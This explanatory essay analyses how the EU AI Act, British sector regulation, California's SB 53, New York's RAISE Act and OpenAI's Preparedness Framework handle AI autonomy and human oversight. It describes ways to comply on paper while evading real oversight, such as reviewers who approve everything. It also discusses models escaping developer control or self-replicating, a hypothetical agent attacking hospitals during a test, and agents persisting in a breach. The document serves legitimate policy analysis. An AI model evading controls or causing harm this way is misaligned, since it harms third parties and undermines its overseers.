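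General-purpose models have separate rules. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training computation, level of autonomy, access to tools, and number of business users. The criteria cover both what a model can do and how widely it is used, but the annex doesn't weight them.

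| Part of the Act | What an inspector could check | How a developer could comply without lowering risk |
|---|---|---|
| List of high-risk uses | The purpose stated in the instructions and marketing | Present the system as doing only preparatory work for a person |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A working stop function and clear instructions | Provide both for reviewers who approve everything |
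| Criteria for systemic risk (Annex XIII) | Training computation and number of business users | Report autonomy from a test in which the model needed a lot of help |

The first loophole exists because a system on the list is exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, doesn't pose a significant risk and doesn't profile people. A program that ranks job applicants therefore remains high-risk even if a manager makes the final choice, but other advisory systems might be exempt even if people follow their advice by habit. The third loophole reflects the lack of an agreed measure of autonomy.

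The oversight duty does not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Banned practices in the original Act | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Listed high-risk uses, including Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

### Knowledge and control in different hands

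Even when these duties apply, they may fit agents badly. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examine the AI Act, data protection law, and British rules for online platforms and financial services. They argue that regulation assumes a company knows what risks it creates and can control them, and that AI agents undermine both assumptions.

The person using an agent sets its goal, and the agent chooses the means, which may include recruiting other agents. Reed and colleagues call control over the goal "goal autonomy" and control over the means "solution autonomy". By this distinction, an agent can act unexpectedly without choosing its own goal, so it wouldn't have to be fully autonomous in Adewumi and colleagues' sense to cause trouble for a regulator.

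Knowledge about the agent is also scattered. Its developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. Another company may adapt it for banks without knowing what each bank plans to do. The bank knows its plans but not the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues think regulators should therefore place duties on the whole supply chain instead of leaving the last company responsible for risks it can't see. (Microsoft, which supplies AI and cloud services, funded their research.)

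Their main criticism of the AI Act is that its detailed procedures encourage box-ticking. An inspector can verify that a company tested its system or filed its documents without judging whether either made the system safer. The procedures may also be too strict for some uses and fail to cover others. A requirement designed for credit scoring might make little sense for moderating a website, while risks that nobody foresaw in 2024 can fall outside the Act's categories.

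Article 26 of the Act requires an organization using a high-risk system to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversight, check the quality of input data it controls, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. The suspension rule is strict, but a company has to notice the warning signs first. Reed and colleagues point out that good monitoring creates evidence that the company knew about a problem, so regulation can give companies a reason to monitor less closely. An inspector would therefore need to examine what the monitoring can detect as well as whether it exists.

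A regulator can avoid some of this by judging results instead of procedures, as data protection law largely does. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate and that it had not understood the model well. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence, holding that an organization that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

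Under a rule of this kind, a developer gains nothing by adding a reviewer who just clicks "approve", and nobody has to measure autonomy. But inspections usually happen after the harm, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. Reed and colleagues add that the rules are less strict in practice than they look. Regulators often go easier on organizations that followed official guidance, so the standard becomes something like due diligence, and following procedures matters again.

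Reed and colleagues propose that an AI system should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. British law already uses a similar standard for self-driving cars, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An inspector can compare accident rates for cars, but for work that has no agreed measure of performance, Reed and colleagues suggest review by human professionals.

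A system could meet this standard and still be more dangerous than the people it replaces. Suppose 100 firms each have one trader with a 1% chance of making a disastrous sale on any given day, and the traders' mistakes are independent. On an average day one trader makes that sale, and the market absorbs it. If the firms replace their traders with copies of one model that has the same error rate, and the copies all fail together, then all 100 firms make the sale on the same day, on average once every 100 days. The average number of mistakes is unchanged, but the market may crash. Reed and colleagues recognize the danger of correlated behavior, and the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has called for AI-specific stress tests.

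They also want oversight while a system runs, with access to its logs and the authority to suspend it. They expect regulators to need AI for this, and an official British review of AI in retail finance has recommended that regulators use it.

### Regulating use instead of technology

Britain has followed the context view more openly than the EU. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces its policy of asking existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors. A financial regulator would handle a bank's AI, and a health regulator would handle a hospital's. A 2022 government paper stated that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself".

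This approach gives inspectors a setting they already understand, but it leaves gaps between settings. Reed and colleagues describe an investigation by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, into AI-generated images on the social network X. Ofcom could examine whether X had dealt with the risk of users encountering illegal images there, but its powers did not cover creating such images with the standalone version of Grok, an AI system available outside the network. A company could therefore move a risky feature out of a regulated service without changing it.

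Ritchie and colleagues think Britain also needs a regulator for the development of the most advanced AI. The government elected in 2024 had promised to address that gap but had not done so when they wrote. Their proposal would keep the use-based approach for most AI and add rules for systems that could start causing harm before anyone uses them.

### Conduct without meaningful human oversight

Two American states have written human involvement into their definitions of a catastrophe. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computation used to train them. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage,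 in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar clause. It covered a model that acts with "no meaningful human intervention" and does something that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

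Suppose a user asks an agent to test his company's network, and the agent attacks a chain of hospitals by mistake, causing $1.5 billion in damage. During the attack, it asks for approval 300 times. The user approves every request without reading it, taking an average of two seconds each time.

Under SB 53, the agent probably didn't evade the user's control, since it asked first and he could have refused. Whether the clause on oversight applies depends on the word "meaningful", which the law does not define. If a chance to refuse is enough, the user oversaw the attack and the clause doesn't apply. If oversight must be able to stop a harmful action in practice, the clause does apply, because the user approved 300 requests without reading them. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, because under the first the word "meaningful" would add almost nothing.

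New York's 2025 wording would have covered the case somewhat more easily. The user never changed what the agent did, so it is hard to say that he intervened. If he had read every request and knowingly let the attack continue, California's clause would probably not apply, because he would have been supervising the agent. In New York, a lawyer could still argue that he had not intervened, although another could reply that each approval was an intervention.

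Both clauses leave out attacks that people actively direct, even when AI carries out most of the attack, so a campaign like GTG-1002 could fall outside them however much damage it caused. Prosecutors can charge the people directing such an attack, which may be why legislators drew the line there. But the hospitals would suffer the same damage whether or not people directed the attack, and a developer could have reduced it in the same ways.

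The definition mainly determines which risks a large developer must assess and which incidents it must report, not who pays for the damage. A developer that counted any click on an approval prompt as oversight could leave attacks like the one on the hospitals out of its assessment. It would also have a reason to keep prompts that protect nobody, since each click would be evidence that a person was in charge.

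Neither state requires a test of whether approval is a real check, but an inspector could run one by planting harmful requests among ordinary ones, without carrying them out. If passing required refusing at least ten of 20 planted requests, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, would pass about once in 9,000 attempts, assuming each decision is independent. The inspector would also have to count refusals of harmless requests, because a reviewer who refused everything would otherwise pass.

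Compliance with the rest of SB 53 is easier to check. Officials can see whether a developer has published its framework and investigate whether the developer has followed it. But the developer writes the framework and chooses its thresholds, so it could comply by committing to very little. Publication helps by giving the public a chance to notice weak commitments, though readers may not know enough about the models to tell a cautious threshold from a lax one.

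### OpenAI's change of categories

OpenAI's rules for its own models show how a company's definition of risk can change. Its first Preparedness Framework, a test version published in December 2023, tracked four risks: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI gave autonomy its own category because it could let people run large-scale misuse that adapts to attempts to stop it. The company also thought a model would need autonomy to copy itself out of OpenAI's control, acquire resources or improve itself.

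The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI split up the old autonomy category, moving the ability to speed up AI research into self-improvement and making long-range autonomy and the ability to replicate and adapt research categories. OpenAI studies the risks in research categories but has not attached the same thresholds and safeguards to them. It was still classifying its models under the framework as of September 2026.

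The 2025 version tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could already do in 2021, and if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that the research categories did not yet meet these criteria. The criteria are a sensible way to avoid meaningless thresholds, and they fit the difficulty Feng, McDonald and Zhang's test has in separating autonomy from competence. However, requiring a risk to be measurable can also exclude a serious danger because nobody has found a good test for it.

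In the Hugging Face breach, for example, the cybersecurity category covered the agents' ability to break into computers. OpenAI says their persistence over long periods also contributed, but that is closer to long-range autonomy, which was only a research category. Tracking long-range autonomy might not have prevented the breach, since the staff who investigated the June warning had let the test continue. But it would have given OpenAI a reason to limit long runs beforehand, even for models whose hacking ability it considered manageable.

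OpenAI's framework also covers some models still in development. A model at the "High" level in a tracked category needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well.

OpenAI's thresholds are hard for outsiders to check. A model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. An inspector would need internal data on how researchers worked in 2024 and how much of their later progress came from the model, and two honest inspectors could easily disagree. OpenAI could also appear to stay below the threshold by crediting its engineers with work that the model made possible.

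OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The 2025 version also allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. An inspector could verify the announcement but would find it much harder to establish whether the overall risk had increased, because that depends on what both companies' models can do and who is using them.
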